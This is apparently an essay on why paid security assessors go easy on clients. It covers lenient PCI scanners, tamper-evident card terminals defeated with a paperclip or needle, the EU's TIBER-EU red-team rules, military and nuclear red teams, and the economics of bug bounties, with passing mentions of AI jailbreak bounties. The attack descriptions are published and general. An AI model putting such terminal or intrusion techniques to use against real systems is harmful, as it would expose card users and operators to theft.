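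The scanners had missed most of the flaws that remained, and incentives explain these misses less well. The shop's records show that the scanners sent it between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, partly looking for weaknesses they didn't find. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general website scanners, which don't issue certificates and so have no reason to let a shop pass. Of seven flaws that the certifying scanners had missed, the two commercial products found none and the two free ones found one each. Some flaws are evidently hard for any automated scanner to find. But a company whose customers want to pass also has little reason to build a better scanner, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

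More expensive scanners weren't reliably stricter. The most expensive one left more flaws in place than one costing less than a tenth as much. But the sample was only six scanners, and the researchers had picked companies that looked reputable.

They then checked 1,203 real shopping and payment sites with a gentler scanner of their own, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The most common flaw was failing to check program code loaded from other sites, but 14% of the sites failed to make visitors use an encrypted connection for sensitive information. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the sites had passed a certified scan, because banks demand one. But the sites could also have had these flaws because banks never looked at the scan reports.

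The researchers suggest that a lenient scanning company might earn more, because shops get frustrated when they fail and may go elsewhere, but their experiment didn't test this. They sent their findings to the council, which replied that it keeps changing its test websites so that companies can't learn the answers. It also warns or removes companies after feedback from their customers. That feedback may catch scanners that don't work, but a shop that has just got its certificate is unlikely to complain that the scan was too easy. Another weakness is that scanning companies know when they are taking the approval test. The council could also buy scans while appearing to be an ordinary customer, as Rahaman and colleagues did.

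### A paperclip and a certified terminal

Shops' card terminals also need certificates. For *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two models that British shops used widely, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Visa had certified both. A terminal could pass only if defeating its tamper detection would cost over $25,000, or if planting a device to steal PINs would cost that much, take more than ten hours or set off an alarm. According to the paper, neither terminal met any of these conditions.

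British banks had chosen cheaper cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN, so anyone who tapped the connection between the card and the terminal could read the PIN and enough details to make a fake card. The researchers reached this connection on the Ingenico terminal with a bent paperclip, through a compartment that the shopkeeper could open. They reached it on the Dione by drilling a hole less than a millimetre wide and pushing in a needle. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC and recorded a journalist's PIN without setting off the terminal's alarm.

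Both terminals protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well but protected customers' information weakly. Banks approved the terminals and shops bought them, but British banks often blamed customers for fraud on their cards. Much of the loss from a bad terminal could therefore fall on customers, who had chosen neither the terminal nor its assessor.

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* reports that APACS, the British banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico device. APACS described the evaluation as Common Criteria, an international system for certifying product security, but GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the system in Britain, had no knowledge of the device. APACS had relied on a secret report from a laboratory it wouldn't name, and it isn't clear who chose or paid the laboratory. After the researchers showed APACS the attack,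 it declined to withdraw its approval.

Drimer and colleagues blame the incentives in the certification process, but they also give an explanation unrelated to leniency. The core specifications of the card system ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing, and no single document explained how the parts were meant to protect one another. An industry insider told them that the designers of individual parts had met or exceeded best practice but had no guidance on how their part fitted into the whole. An honest and well-paid assessor who tested each part separately could have passed these terminals too. However, an earlier survey, written with help from Ingenico's engineers, had already described this general type of weakness and suggested physical remedies.

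In a 2012 article, Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson argue that failure to follow the Ware report's recommendations can explain why certifiers didn't detect flaws in banking systems earlier, according to the summary on Light Blue Touchpaper. Ware's task force had wanted outside certifiers, but an association of the banks that would use the Ingenico approved it. The summary attributes some failures to inadequate criteria and others to people subverting the process. Independence would help mainly with subversion, since an independent assessor can still apply the wrong test. The summary also warns that certificates can appear as evidence in court, where a bad one may hurt people who never relied on it.

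### Does competition make assessors more lenient?

When the assessed party pays the assessor, competition can encourage leniency, because the customer may want a lenient report. A plant in Gujarat could look for an auditor who would report favorably, and auditors could win repeat business by becoming known for leniency. They could also undercut careful rivals by skipping the measurements, as the low prices suggest many did. Forty-two audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, so a plant that disliked its auditor had plenty of alternatives.

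A market with only a few large assessors might produce more honest reports, because each assessor has more reputation to protect and clients have fewer alternatives. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration can improve incentives, but add that recent American experience shows even very concentrated markets don't reliably produce honest reports without oversight.

Two studies examined credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay and are often paid by the borrower. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of securities built from pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the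 business side, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades.

Both teams worked for the same agency, so its reputation alone can't explain why one was more accurate. Neither study compares markets with many agencies to markets with few, so they don't show that competition itself causes the harm. They suggest that an assessor becomes more lenient the more it has to lose from displeasing a client. If so, more rivals would matter because they make it easier for the client to leave.

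### Clients who want to know the truth

The case against letting clients choose and pay their assessors depends on the client wanting to pass. A company that orders a penetration test so that its engineers can repair the flaws wastes its money if the testers go easy on it. The same company may prefer a lenient scan when it only needs a certificate for its bank. The conflict of interest is therefore worst when the report is for an outsider and the client wants only to satisfy that outsider.

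A client that buys a certificate may still suffer if it is wrong. The American retailer Target had been marked as compliant with the card companies' standard, yet it leaked the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013. Card companies can also fine a merchant if a breach results from failing to meet the standard. These risks give merchants some reason to want a thorough scan. But a breach may never happen, whereas a merchant that fails a scan must make repairs straight away or risk trouble with its bank.

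In a related study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accurate reporting could charge higher prices, even under the old system. Some plants were apparently willing to pay more for an auditor whom others would believe. This supports the argument that paid assessors have a reason to protect their reputations, but auditors in the same market reported 29% of readings falsely, so reputation was not enough to keep them honest.

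In security, outsiders may be unable to find out which assessors did badly. Some of the scanning companies that Rahaman and colleagues tested forbid customers to publish test results, so the researchers left out all the names. Their paper reports that one scanner left 7 flaws and another 25, but a shop owner can't tell from it which one to hire. The laboratory behind the Ingenico report was even better protected, because outsiders could not connect it with the paperclip attack at all.

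Customers can punish a failure when they know who was responsible. In 2006, Shell withdrew the card terminals from its British fuel stations after criminals tampered with them, and the supplier later sold its terminal business and left the market. Drimer and colleagues reported that by 2008 two manufacturers appeared to control most of the market, and that all but the largest merchants tended to get their terminals from their bank, which often offered only one make. Most shops therefore had little choice of terminal and relied on the certificate to judge whether it was safe.

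## How are security red teams organised so that they can report failure?

A large European bank undergoing a red-team exercise chooses and pays its own attackers, much as a factory in Gujarat chose its own auditor. Its supervisor follows the exercise closely, which gives the bank a reason to prefer attackers who achieve little. The rules therefore have to make a bad result easy to produce and hard to hide, while still letting the bank choose its attackers.

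Since January 2025, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has required financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years. This is a full red-team exercise, aimed at the firm's staff and procedures as well as its software, and run on the live systems that customers are using. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements, which follow TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The current version, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), is a handbook for running the tests.

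The firms include the most important banks, clearing houses, the leading stock exchanges and very large insurers. A payment company also qualifies if it has handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. An authority can excuse a firm whose importance and technical risks don't justify a test.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank forms a control team, proposes what to test and hires the testers | Up to 6 months |
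| Threat intelligence | An outside firm works out who might attack the bank, and how | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | The red team turns this into a detailed plan | About 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | The red team attacks in secret | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and replay | Attackers and defenders write separate reports and go through the attack together | Up to 10 weeks |
| Repair plan | The bank summarises the findings and says how it will deal with them | Up to 8 weeks after the authority has checked both reports |

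A test that uses all of this time lasts more than a year.

### Keeping the defenders in the dark

The authority tells the bank that it must hold a test, though the two can discuss the timing. The bank then appoints a control team, a few senior employees who run the exercise from inside. Apart from them, only the bank's board, the testers, the intelligence firm and the authority may know about it, and they use a code name where they can. Nobody tells the blue team, because staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual and would make the bank look better defended than it is.

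The control team could ruin the test by tipping off a colleague, so it must consult the authority's test manager before it involves any member of the blue team. Each test has a manager and at least one alternate, who are independent of the control team and aren't accountable for the outcome. They can refuse to recognise a test if somebody compromises its secrecy or if there are strong signs of foul play. The European Commission also strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test. A bank will probably be franker with an official who isn't also inspecting it.

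A bank could also protect itself by keeping its weakest system out of the test. It therefore has to list every critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. If it leaves a function out of the test, it must explain why in writing, and both its board and the authority approve the document. Large banks will still leave some functions out, because the ECB suggests a maximum of about ten per test.

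For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one "flag", a specific objective for the red team. In a payment system, a flag might be gaining the ability to alter a transfer. Flags make failure hard to dispute, because once the red team has gained that ability, the bank's managers can't dismiss the danger as theoretical.

### Who may play the attacker?

An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. It must supply five references from earlier assignments and carry insurance against its own negligence and misconduct. Its members may not work for an intelligence firm that is helping to defend the bank at the same time. The bank has to show the test manager that the team qualifies before signing a contract, and the authority can block the choice.

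This arrangement is weaker than the one in Gujarat, where researchers assigned the auditors at random. A European bank can still choose the gentlest qualified team. The authority can reject teams that are incompetent or have an obvious conflict of interest, but it is harder to screen out a competent team that wants to be invited back.

Some firms may use their own employees as attackers, if the authority approves. These firms must use outsiders for every third test, and a team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. Internal testers must have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for at least a year. They can't belong to the team that responds to security incidents, because they would be attacking their own work. The most important banks, which the ECB supervises directly, may not use internal testers.

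The ECB objects to internal testers partly for practical reasons. They know what the bank's alarms can detect, which a real intruder would have to discover, and they may be too used to its systems to notice what is odd about them. The ECB also sees a higher risk that internal testers will be less open about what happened. An employee who embarrasses the head of security may have to keep working with him. Outside testers can leave when the job is over, though they may hope to be hired again.

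### Choosing the attack

An outside intelligence firm writes the attack scenarios, even when the testers are the bank's own employees, because a bank that wrote its own might choose attacks it already knew how to stop. The firm looks for stolen passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, revealing posts by staff and information for sale on criminal forums. It then describes the groups most likely to attack the bank and proposes scenarios that cover every function in the test.

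The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios after hearing from the testers, the intelligence firm and the test manager. Together, the scenarios must include an attack that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. At most one scenario can be speculative, to allow for methods that criminals haven't used yet. The bank keeps some influence over the choice because the head of the control team is its employee, but the authority has to approve the report that contains the scenarios.

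The red team then writes its attack plan, including rules of engagement that state which techniques it may use and how far it may deceive staff. Its contract also forbids bribing or threatening employees, destroying equipment without permission and attacking systems outside the agreed scope. The rules protect the attackers as well as the bank, since a tester with written permission can explain exactly how she broke in without admitting to a crime. Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams should adopt formal rules like these, partly because they make testers and owners accountable to each other.

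The control team and the test manager must both approve any later change to the plan, including its targets. This means the bank can't narrow the test on its own if the attackers are close to finding something embarrassing.

### Twelve weeks of attack

During the attack, the red team reports at least once a week to both the control team and the test manager. The authority therefore learns about a break-in within days from the people who carried it out, long before the bank writes its own summary. These meetings also make it easier to judge how hard the testers tried, because they have to describe their attempts to an official who should know enough to challenge them.

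In an ordinary penetration test, a team that can't get through the bank's outer defences might run out of time and file a clean report without having tested the systems behind them. Under the European rules, the control team can give the red team a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's access to the internal network, which a real attacker might have gained with more time or fewer scruples. The control team shouldn't hand over the flag itself or switch off any security controls, and the red team must list every leg-up in its report.

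The blue team may also catch the attackers. The control team then has to keep the response from escalating too far, for example to a call to the police. It also has to propose a way to continue in secret, which the test manager must agree to. One method, called catch-and-release, lets the attackers resume after they are detected. If the test can no longer be kept secret, the two sides can finish it together in the open, but only as a last resort and with the authority's consent.

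The control team can also halt the attack if it threatens to damage live systems. A nervous bank might be tempted to claim such a threat when the attackers are doing well. The control team is supposed to consult the test manager before suspending a test, which makes a false claim harder, but no outsider can judge the risk to a bank's systems as well as the bank's own engineers.

### Two accounts of the same attack

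When the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team about it. The red team has four weeks to write its report. The report must cover the flags the team missed and the methods that failed, as well as its successes, so readers can see how hard the attackers tried.

The blue team writes its own report, which lists the steps it detected, with entries from its logs, and gives its opinion of the attackers' findings. The two teams then replay the attack step by step. The defenders can challenge claims that don't match their logs, and the attackers can point out an alarm that nobody looked at. They also discuss what the attackers could have done with more time. The main findings should be confirmed by the end, because the defenders, who have every reason to dispute them, have had the chance to do so.

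The red team sends its report to the bank's control team, which must pass it on to the test manager without undue delay. The bank could try to soften the report first, but it would have to be confident that none of the testers would mention the change, because the test manager has heard the weekly accounts and can speak to the testers directly.

The bank then writes a summary and a repair plan. For every finding, the plan must state the underlying cause, the proposed fix, who is responsible for it and what could happen if the bank does nothing. Because the plan names who is responsible, that person can't easily claim that the problem belonged to another department, though they can still fall behind or run out of money.

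### A certificate without a grade

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly. It records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and whether the bank used internal testers, but not how far the attackers got. The ECB states that a test doesn't end in a "pass or fail", so a bank that lost every flag gets the same kind of document as one that lost none.

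A European bank therefore gains much less from lenient attackers than an online shop does from a lenient scanner. The bank risks losing the attestation if it cheats or runs the test badly. Authorities in other countries can also accept the attestation, which may spare the bank from repeating the test for each of them. The attestation rule probably does more than any other in the scheme to let a red team report failure.

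Managers of a bank tested under the TIBER-EU framework still have reasons to hope for a short report, because many findings mean expensive repairs and awkward meetings. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the banks that the ECB supervises directly, describes a well-run test as both a learning experience and an effective supervisory tool. The bank's regular supervisors take part and may follow up on the findings, although under the framework they should remember that a test is a snapshot and that its purpose is to help the bank improve.

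### The same findings year after year

Britain's scheme for banks, CBEST, is older than TIBER-EU, and the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the scheme's tenth anniversary. British regulators combine recent test findings into a yearly report so that firms that weren't tested can learn from those that were. The latest, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), draws on tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and firms that run the financial markets' shared systems. The regulators published it in January 2026, and it adds no new requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). The regulators suggest that company boards use it when questioning the people in charge of security.

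These reports present results for the firms as a group, which spares each firm some embarrassment and makes failures easier to share. It also prevents customers from finding out which bank did badly.

The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) stressed that the findings had "again" shown the importance of cyber hygiene, the basic practices that prevent many common attacks. Firms may not be learning, or each year's tests may cover different firms. Attackers also prefer the easiest way in. If a stolen password works, a red team doesn't need to look for an obscure software flaw, so basic mistakes will feature heavily in its reports even at firms that make few of them.

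The American armed forces have their own cyber red teams, which the National Security Agency certifies. Their results reach Congress partly through the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 and placed it outside the organisations that develop and buy the weapons. The director answers to the defence secretary and sends Congress an annual report. Programme managers therefore have no authority over the person who publishes their weapons' test results.

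In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed several years of these tests. In one, a two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and took full control of it within a day. Officials in charge of some weapons thought their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. In another case, the testers found that only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment had been corrected. The Pentagon's inspector general also reported in 2020 that parts of the department hadn't consistently fixed the flaws that red teams had found. The testers had been free to report failure, but nobody had made sure that the systems' owners acted on their reports.

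The director's legal status doesn't protect the size of the office. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work. Congress still gets an annual report, but an office with half the staff will find it harder to check as many weapons.

### Inside a published report

Most red-team reports stay secret because they would be useful to criminals. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sometimes publishes accounts of its own exercises without naming the organisation it tested. One from November 2024 describes an attack on a critical infrastructure operator that had asked for the test.

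CISA's team first tried and failed to trick employees with fraudulent emails. It then found a web shell, a small program that lets someone control a server remotely, which another company had left there after an earlier security assessment. The team used it to reach the internal network, take over the system that manages user accounts and get into several sensitive business systems. The defenders noticed some of the early activity but were slow to act.

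The published account explains each step in enough technical detail for other organisations to look for the same weaknesses. It also covers the decisions behind those weaknesses. The operator relied too heavily on software that watches individual computers and had too few protections on the network. Its security staff had already identified one weakness, but its leaders gave fixing it a low priority because they misjudged the risk.

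An internal report had not been enough to get that weakness fixed, and a successful attack was harder to ignore. CISA's team also had little to lose by describing the leaders' mistake, because it works for the government and doesn't depend on the operator for its next job.

### Guards who supply the attackers

Mock attacks on American nuclear power plants show why attackers and defenders should be kept apart. In these exercises, a team posing as terrorists tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. In 2003 the GAO criticised the exercises for using attackers without training in terrorist tactics, and the industry agreed to set up a permanent, better-trained team. In 2004 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded about half of the plants.

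A successful mock attack at one of those plants would show that the attackers' own employer had failed to defend it. The attackers could work out without being told that their company would prefer them to go easy. At a plant guarded by a competitor, they might have had the opposite incentive. The GAO told Congress in September 2004 that the arrangement raised questions about the team's independence.

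The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the plants, replied that its own staff designed the exercises and judged the results. It also required the attackers to be managed separately from the guards and barred attackers from exercises at their home plants. These measures dealt with the most obvious conflicts, but NRC staff still couldn't control how hard the attackers tried, and might not notice if they ran a little slower than they could. In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that might influence the exercises.

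In June 2003, Wackenhut's guards at a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee won all four mock battles in a test, although computer simulations had predicted that they would clearly lose two. The Energy Department's inspector general found that two guards had seen the simulations beforehand and concluded that the results were tainted. Here the defenders cheated, and it came to light because an official thought their result was too good.

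### Reports that went nowhere

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a red team that tried to smuggle weapons and fake bombs through airports. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the commission investigating the September 2001 attacks that the team had easily broken through security and that its superiors had ignored the results. He said managers had told the team not to write up some findings and not to return to airports where it had found especially serious problems. He also said they had started warning airports about tests.

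Dzakovic had taken his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower disclosures. The official inquiry that followed found serious mismanagement of the red-team programme, but it didn't establish that the FAA had deliberately suppressed the findings. The two accounts differ on motive, but in both the FAA made poor use of its red team's findings.

Acting on the findings might not have prevented the attacks, because the hijackers carried small knives and the rules of the time allowed passengers to take short blades on board. But the case shows that a red team's findings can be ignored when it reports only to the organisation they embarrass. The FAA was responsible for the security being tested, so every successful attack by the team reflected badly on the FAA. In the European scheme, an authority outside the bank receives weekly updates on the red team's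 attack, the bank must write a repair plan, and nobody at the bank can decide to skip the report.

### Sinking the fleet twice

In the summer of 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game with about 13,500 participants and a mix of real and simulated forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked first, using missiles and small boats. In the game, he sank 16 American ships.

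The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. Van Riper later said that they had told him to leave his air defences exposed and had not let him fire at aircraft bringing in American troops. When he learned that his staff were getting instructions that contradicted his own, he stopped commanding his side.

General Peter Pace, then the second most senior officer in the American military, defended the decision to revive the fleet. He argued that everyone would have learned less if the losing side had sat idle for the rest of the exercise. Officers at the command that ran the game also denied rigging it. They had gathered thousands of people to try out many things, and a sea battle was only one of them.

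Pace had a point about restarting the exercise, which needn't distort the findings if the report makes clear what happened before the restart. European testers do much the same for the attackers when they let a captured red team go free and continue. The later restrictions did more damage because they decided who would win. According to the command's own report, the limits on the opposing force eventually made the end result scripted and guaranteed an American victory. That victory was therefore not evidence that the new methods of fighting worked.

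The European rules allow such limits, but the red team must report every change to its plan and the authority must approve it. Van Riper had no outside official to appeal to, since the people who restricted him were also running the experiment and hoping it would succeed.

### What red-team members gain

Most members of security red teams earn a salary or a fixed fee, so unlike bug-bounty hunters they make no more from a test that finds ten flaws than from one that finds none. Red teams rely on other things to keep members trying, such as weekly meetings, a specific flag to capture and the pleasure of getting into places where they aren't supposed to be.

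Promotion may matter more to employees than this month's pay. If the head of security runs the blue team and also writes the red team's appraisals, each flag the red team captures reflects slightly badly on the person who decides on its members' promotion. European firms that use internal testers need a policy on conflicts of interest, but the Commission's regulation doesn't specify who should write the appraisals. A sensible firm would give that job to someone outside the defenders' chain of command, such as the chief risk officer.

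Outside testers depend on repeat contracts. The requirement for five references keeps beginners away from live banking systems, but it also makes a tester's next job depend partly on the goodwill of earlier clients. At the end of a European test, the control team and the blue team give written feedback on the attackers, who give feedback on them in return. A client that wants to improve will recommend a team that found many weaknesses, but a security chief who has had a bad quarter may prefer people who were easier to work with. The attestation reduces this pressure because the bank gets it whatever the testers find, though a supervisor's questions about the findings can restore some of it.

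Security researchers often gain standing among their peers by finding failures. A researcher who breaks a well-known product can present the attack at a conference, and other specialists will remember it. Members of a bank's red team usually can't do this, because they need permission to disclose the results. Their reputation depends on word of mouth from the few people who took part, including the test managers, who can compare teams if they have seen several at work.

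The armed forces have particular trouble rewarding good attackers. The Pentagon's test office has repeatedly warned that its red teams are overstretched and lose experienced members to private companies, which pay better. A talented military hacker usually has to leave the armed forces to earn much more for finding flaws.

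## What happens when attackers are paid for each flaw they find?

Unlike a bank's red team, bug hunters (people who search for flaws under a bug bounty) earn nothing if they search for a month and find none. Some hunt full-time, while others are academics or have jobs at other companies.

Netscape, which made an early web browser, pioneered bug bounties in 1995, according to Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. The Pentagon announced its own bounty in March 2016. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) thought this might set a standard, since it came from "one of the most paranoid organizations in the world". AI companies now run similar bounties for jailbreaks.

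### From scope to payment

A company starts by publishing a scope, which lists the websites, apps or devices that hunters may attack and the methods they may not use. The scope also gives hunters legal permission, but this doesn't always protect them. The Parallax's *Bug bounties have bugs of their own* describes a researcher who took part in a company's bounty and then went public about its attempts to intimidate him.

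A hunter who finds a flaw writes a report explaining how to reproduce it. The company's engineers then triage the reports, sorting them into valid, duplicate and invalid, and ranking the valid ones by severity. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Google, describes how this works at the company, which runs one of the world's largest programmes. Most reports don't lead the engineers to a flaw in a product. For those that do, Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, which depend on the target's importance and the kind of attack the flaw allows. Reviewers set the actual payment, and may add money for a good report or subtract it if the flaw is hard to exploit. In 2023 Google paid 632 hunters from 68 countries.

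If several hunters report the same flaw, the company usually pays only the first. Hunters give the company time to fix the flaw before they publish the details, a custom known as responsible disclosure. Many companies run their bounty programmes through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

A bounty rewards only confirmed findings, but the company paying for them also decides which ones to confirm. Unlike a factory in Gujarat, which wanted its auditor to find little, a company with a bounty may be glad to hear about its flaws. But it can still save money by calling a report a duplicate or the flaw minor.

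### A price on breaking in

Software buyers can rarely tell a secure product from an insecure one, so software makers gain little by spending money on security. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed a number that buyers could understand, the "cost to break" a system, which is the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of discovering and exploiting a flaw in it.

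A bounty can measure how much it costs to break a system. Suppose the maker offers $10,000 for every new flaw, repairs each one and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $10,000 would profit by reporting it, so when the reports stop, the cost to break the system is probably at least $10,000. The maker can also test a rival's product by offering, say, $2,000 for a single flaw in it. If someone accepts, a criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price, so breaking the rival's product costs at most $2,000. RSA, a security company, had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys used in its encryption.

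In *How to Buy Better Testing*, Schechter (2002) suggested starting with a low reward for each flaw and letting it rise, because paying $10,000 for a flaw that took an afternoon to find would be wasteful. The person who can find a flaw at the lowest cost can't wait long for a higher reward, because somebody else may find it once the reward exceeds their own cost of doing so. Schechter describes the result as a market in which competition keeps the price of a flaw fair and the price measures the product's quality.

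In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) pointed out that a buyer who starts with a low reward and raises it until someone reports a flaw is running a Dutch auction in reverse. In an ordinary Dutch auction, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. In Ozment's example, a company offers $100 for a security flaw and adds a dollar an hour. (He writes "a day", but his calculations use hours.) The reward drops back to $100 after each valid report, and reaches $436 if two weeks pass without one.

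The company can estimate its bill in advance. Each flaw earns $100 plus whatever the reward has gained since the last report, and those gains can't exceed the total rise over the whole period. If the reward rises by $24 a day and hunters find 20 flaws in 60 days, the company pays at most 20 × $100 plus 60 × $24, or $3,440.

Once the product is on sale, the unclaimed reward serves as advertising. In the example, the reward restarts at $250. After 32 days without a report, it has grown to $1,018, and the company tells the trade press that anyone who can break in will receive it.

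### When nobody claims the reward

This reasoning assumes that a finder would take the company's money. If a company offers $50,000 for a flaw that a criminal would buy for $200,000, the reward may go unclaimed while criminals use the flaw. Ozment accepts that a company won't hear about flaws that sell for more on the black market, or that the finder would rather exploit himself. The price gap may be wide. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, cite an analysis that found the black market paid much higher prices for unknown flaws and government agencies made up a significant share of the buyers.

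A finder can also sell the same flaw twice, first to the company and then to a criminal who wants to use it before it is repaired. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if attackers use the flaw before the repair is ready. This deters only finders who would earn less from the resale than the amount withheld.

An unclaimed reward may also mean that nobody looked. Learning an unfamiliar product can take a long time, and hunters must do it before they have any chance of earning. Ozment considers this a serious deterrent and recommends high early rewards to draw people in. The reward therefore measures what it would cost people who might plausibly take part to break the product, and a former employee who already knows the code could do it for much less.

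Even an accurate price may be too low to reassure anyone. Ozment reckons that a $1,018 reward protects information worth a total of $1,018 across all customers. Any widely used product protects information worth far more. He thinks the figure is mainly useful for comparing products, and that attackers often struggle to turn stolen access into money.

The auction also gives people ways to cheat. Testers could agree not to report anything until the reward has grown, or an engineer could plant a flaw and split the reward with a friend outside the company. The company could have someone report a planted flaw to reset a reward that had become expensive. Ozment proposes that a trusted third party hold the money, check the reports and rank their severity, which would also stop the company from playing down a flaw to save money.

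Security researcher Eric Rescorla raised a deeper objection, arguing that finding flaws may not make software safer. If a product has many flaws scattered at random, fixing one leaves attackers with plenty of others, and they might never have found that one anyway. Laszka and colleagues describe later work by Ozment and Schechter, which found that the flaws in the original code of the OpenBSD operating system were running out. Ozment also found that people often discovered the same OpenBSD flaw independently. Both results suggest that looking for flaws is worthwhile, at least in OpenBSD.

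### Cheaper than hiring?

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the web browsers Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the programme | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of repaired flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

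Each programme paid a little over $500 a day in bounties, about what a salaried developer costs according to SecurityWeek's account of the study. Each company therefore found about a quarter of the flaws in its advisories for roughly the price of one employee. Few employees could find 190 serious flaws in three years, let alone 501. However, the companies also had to pay staff to read all the reports.

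Chrome's bounty program paid for more than twice as many flaws as Firefox's, with almost the same money. Chrome's rewards were usually small but could be very large, whereas Firefox's were fixed. The chance of a large reward may have attracted bug hunters, but the browsers also differed in design, and Firefox had far more flaws of critical severity.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) used private data from HackerOne and found evidence that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in that finding.

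Atefi and colleagues found that outside hunters, the companies' own security teams and real attackers tended to find different kinds of flaws in the same two browsers. A bounty therefore adds to what the staff would have found, but hunters may still overlook the flaws that attackers prefer.

### Why newcomers find more

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne to see whether a company does better by attracting new bug hunters or keeping its existing ones. Programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many flaws reported.

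Individual hunters, by contrast, soon stopped finding flaws in a given programme. On the researchers' fitted curves, hunters reached a tenth flaw in the same programme about one-seventieth as often as a first. Their total earnings by the tenth flaw were about 25 times what the first had brought, too little to make up for the lower odds of getting that far. Hunters who moved between programmes did better. Across all 35 programmes, they reached a tenth flaw about one-eleventh as often as a first, and their total earnings by then were about 17 times what the first had brought.

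One explanation is that each hunter has particular skills and habits, and so tries things that nobody else would. Once she has found the flaws these can reveal, she finds little more, even if she keeps looking. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation. Thirty people reviewed a small web application containing seven flaws. None of them found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time.

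Discoveries also declined after a programme's launch. After ten weeks, a typical programme received about 40% as many per week as in its first week, and after a year about 20%. Twitter's programme was an exception, with an almost steady rate. Each new programme that opened on HackerOne was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme.

Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to recruit new hunters instead of trying to keep successful ones, and to draw hunters' attention to major updates, which contain new code. Their data can't show how many hours anyone spent searching. Hunters may also have chosen certain programmes because those products had more flaws, which could partly explain the link between the number of hunters and the number of flaws.

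### Google triples its top reward

Google had left the rewards in its main programme largely unchanged since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and kept the maximum for its least important ones the same. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, excluding flaws found through special grants and events.

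The number of confirmed flaws in the main programme rose from roughly 37 to 50 a month. Confirmed flaws in two other Google programmes, which hadn't changed their reward tables, rose from a combined 14.9 to 16.5 a month. The main programme's increase is clear when comparing averages, but less clear in two tests that looked for a jump or a steeper trend starting in July. Because hunters can take months to find a flaw, some of the effect may have come later.

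Overall, a doubling of the average payment went with only about 20% more flaws. Reports of the most valuable flaws rose much more. Hunters reported six flaws in the most important systems in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. Google's average payment for these flaws rose from about $7,400 to $16,600, and its total spending on them rose from about $45,000 in the first period to about $330,000 in the second. With so few flaws, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

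Many of those 20 flaws had probably been there before July 2024, so the small number of claims at the old price did not mean that few flaws remained.

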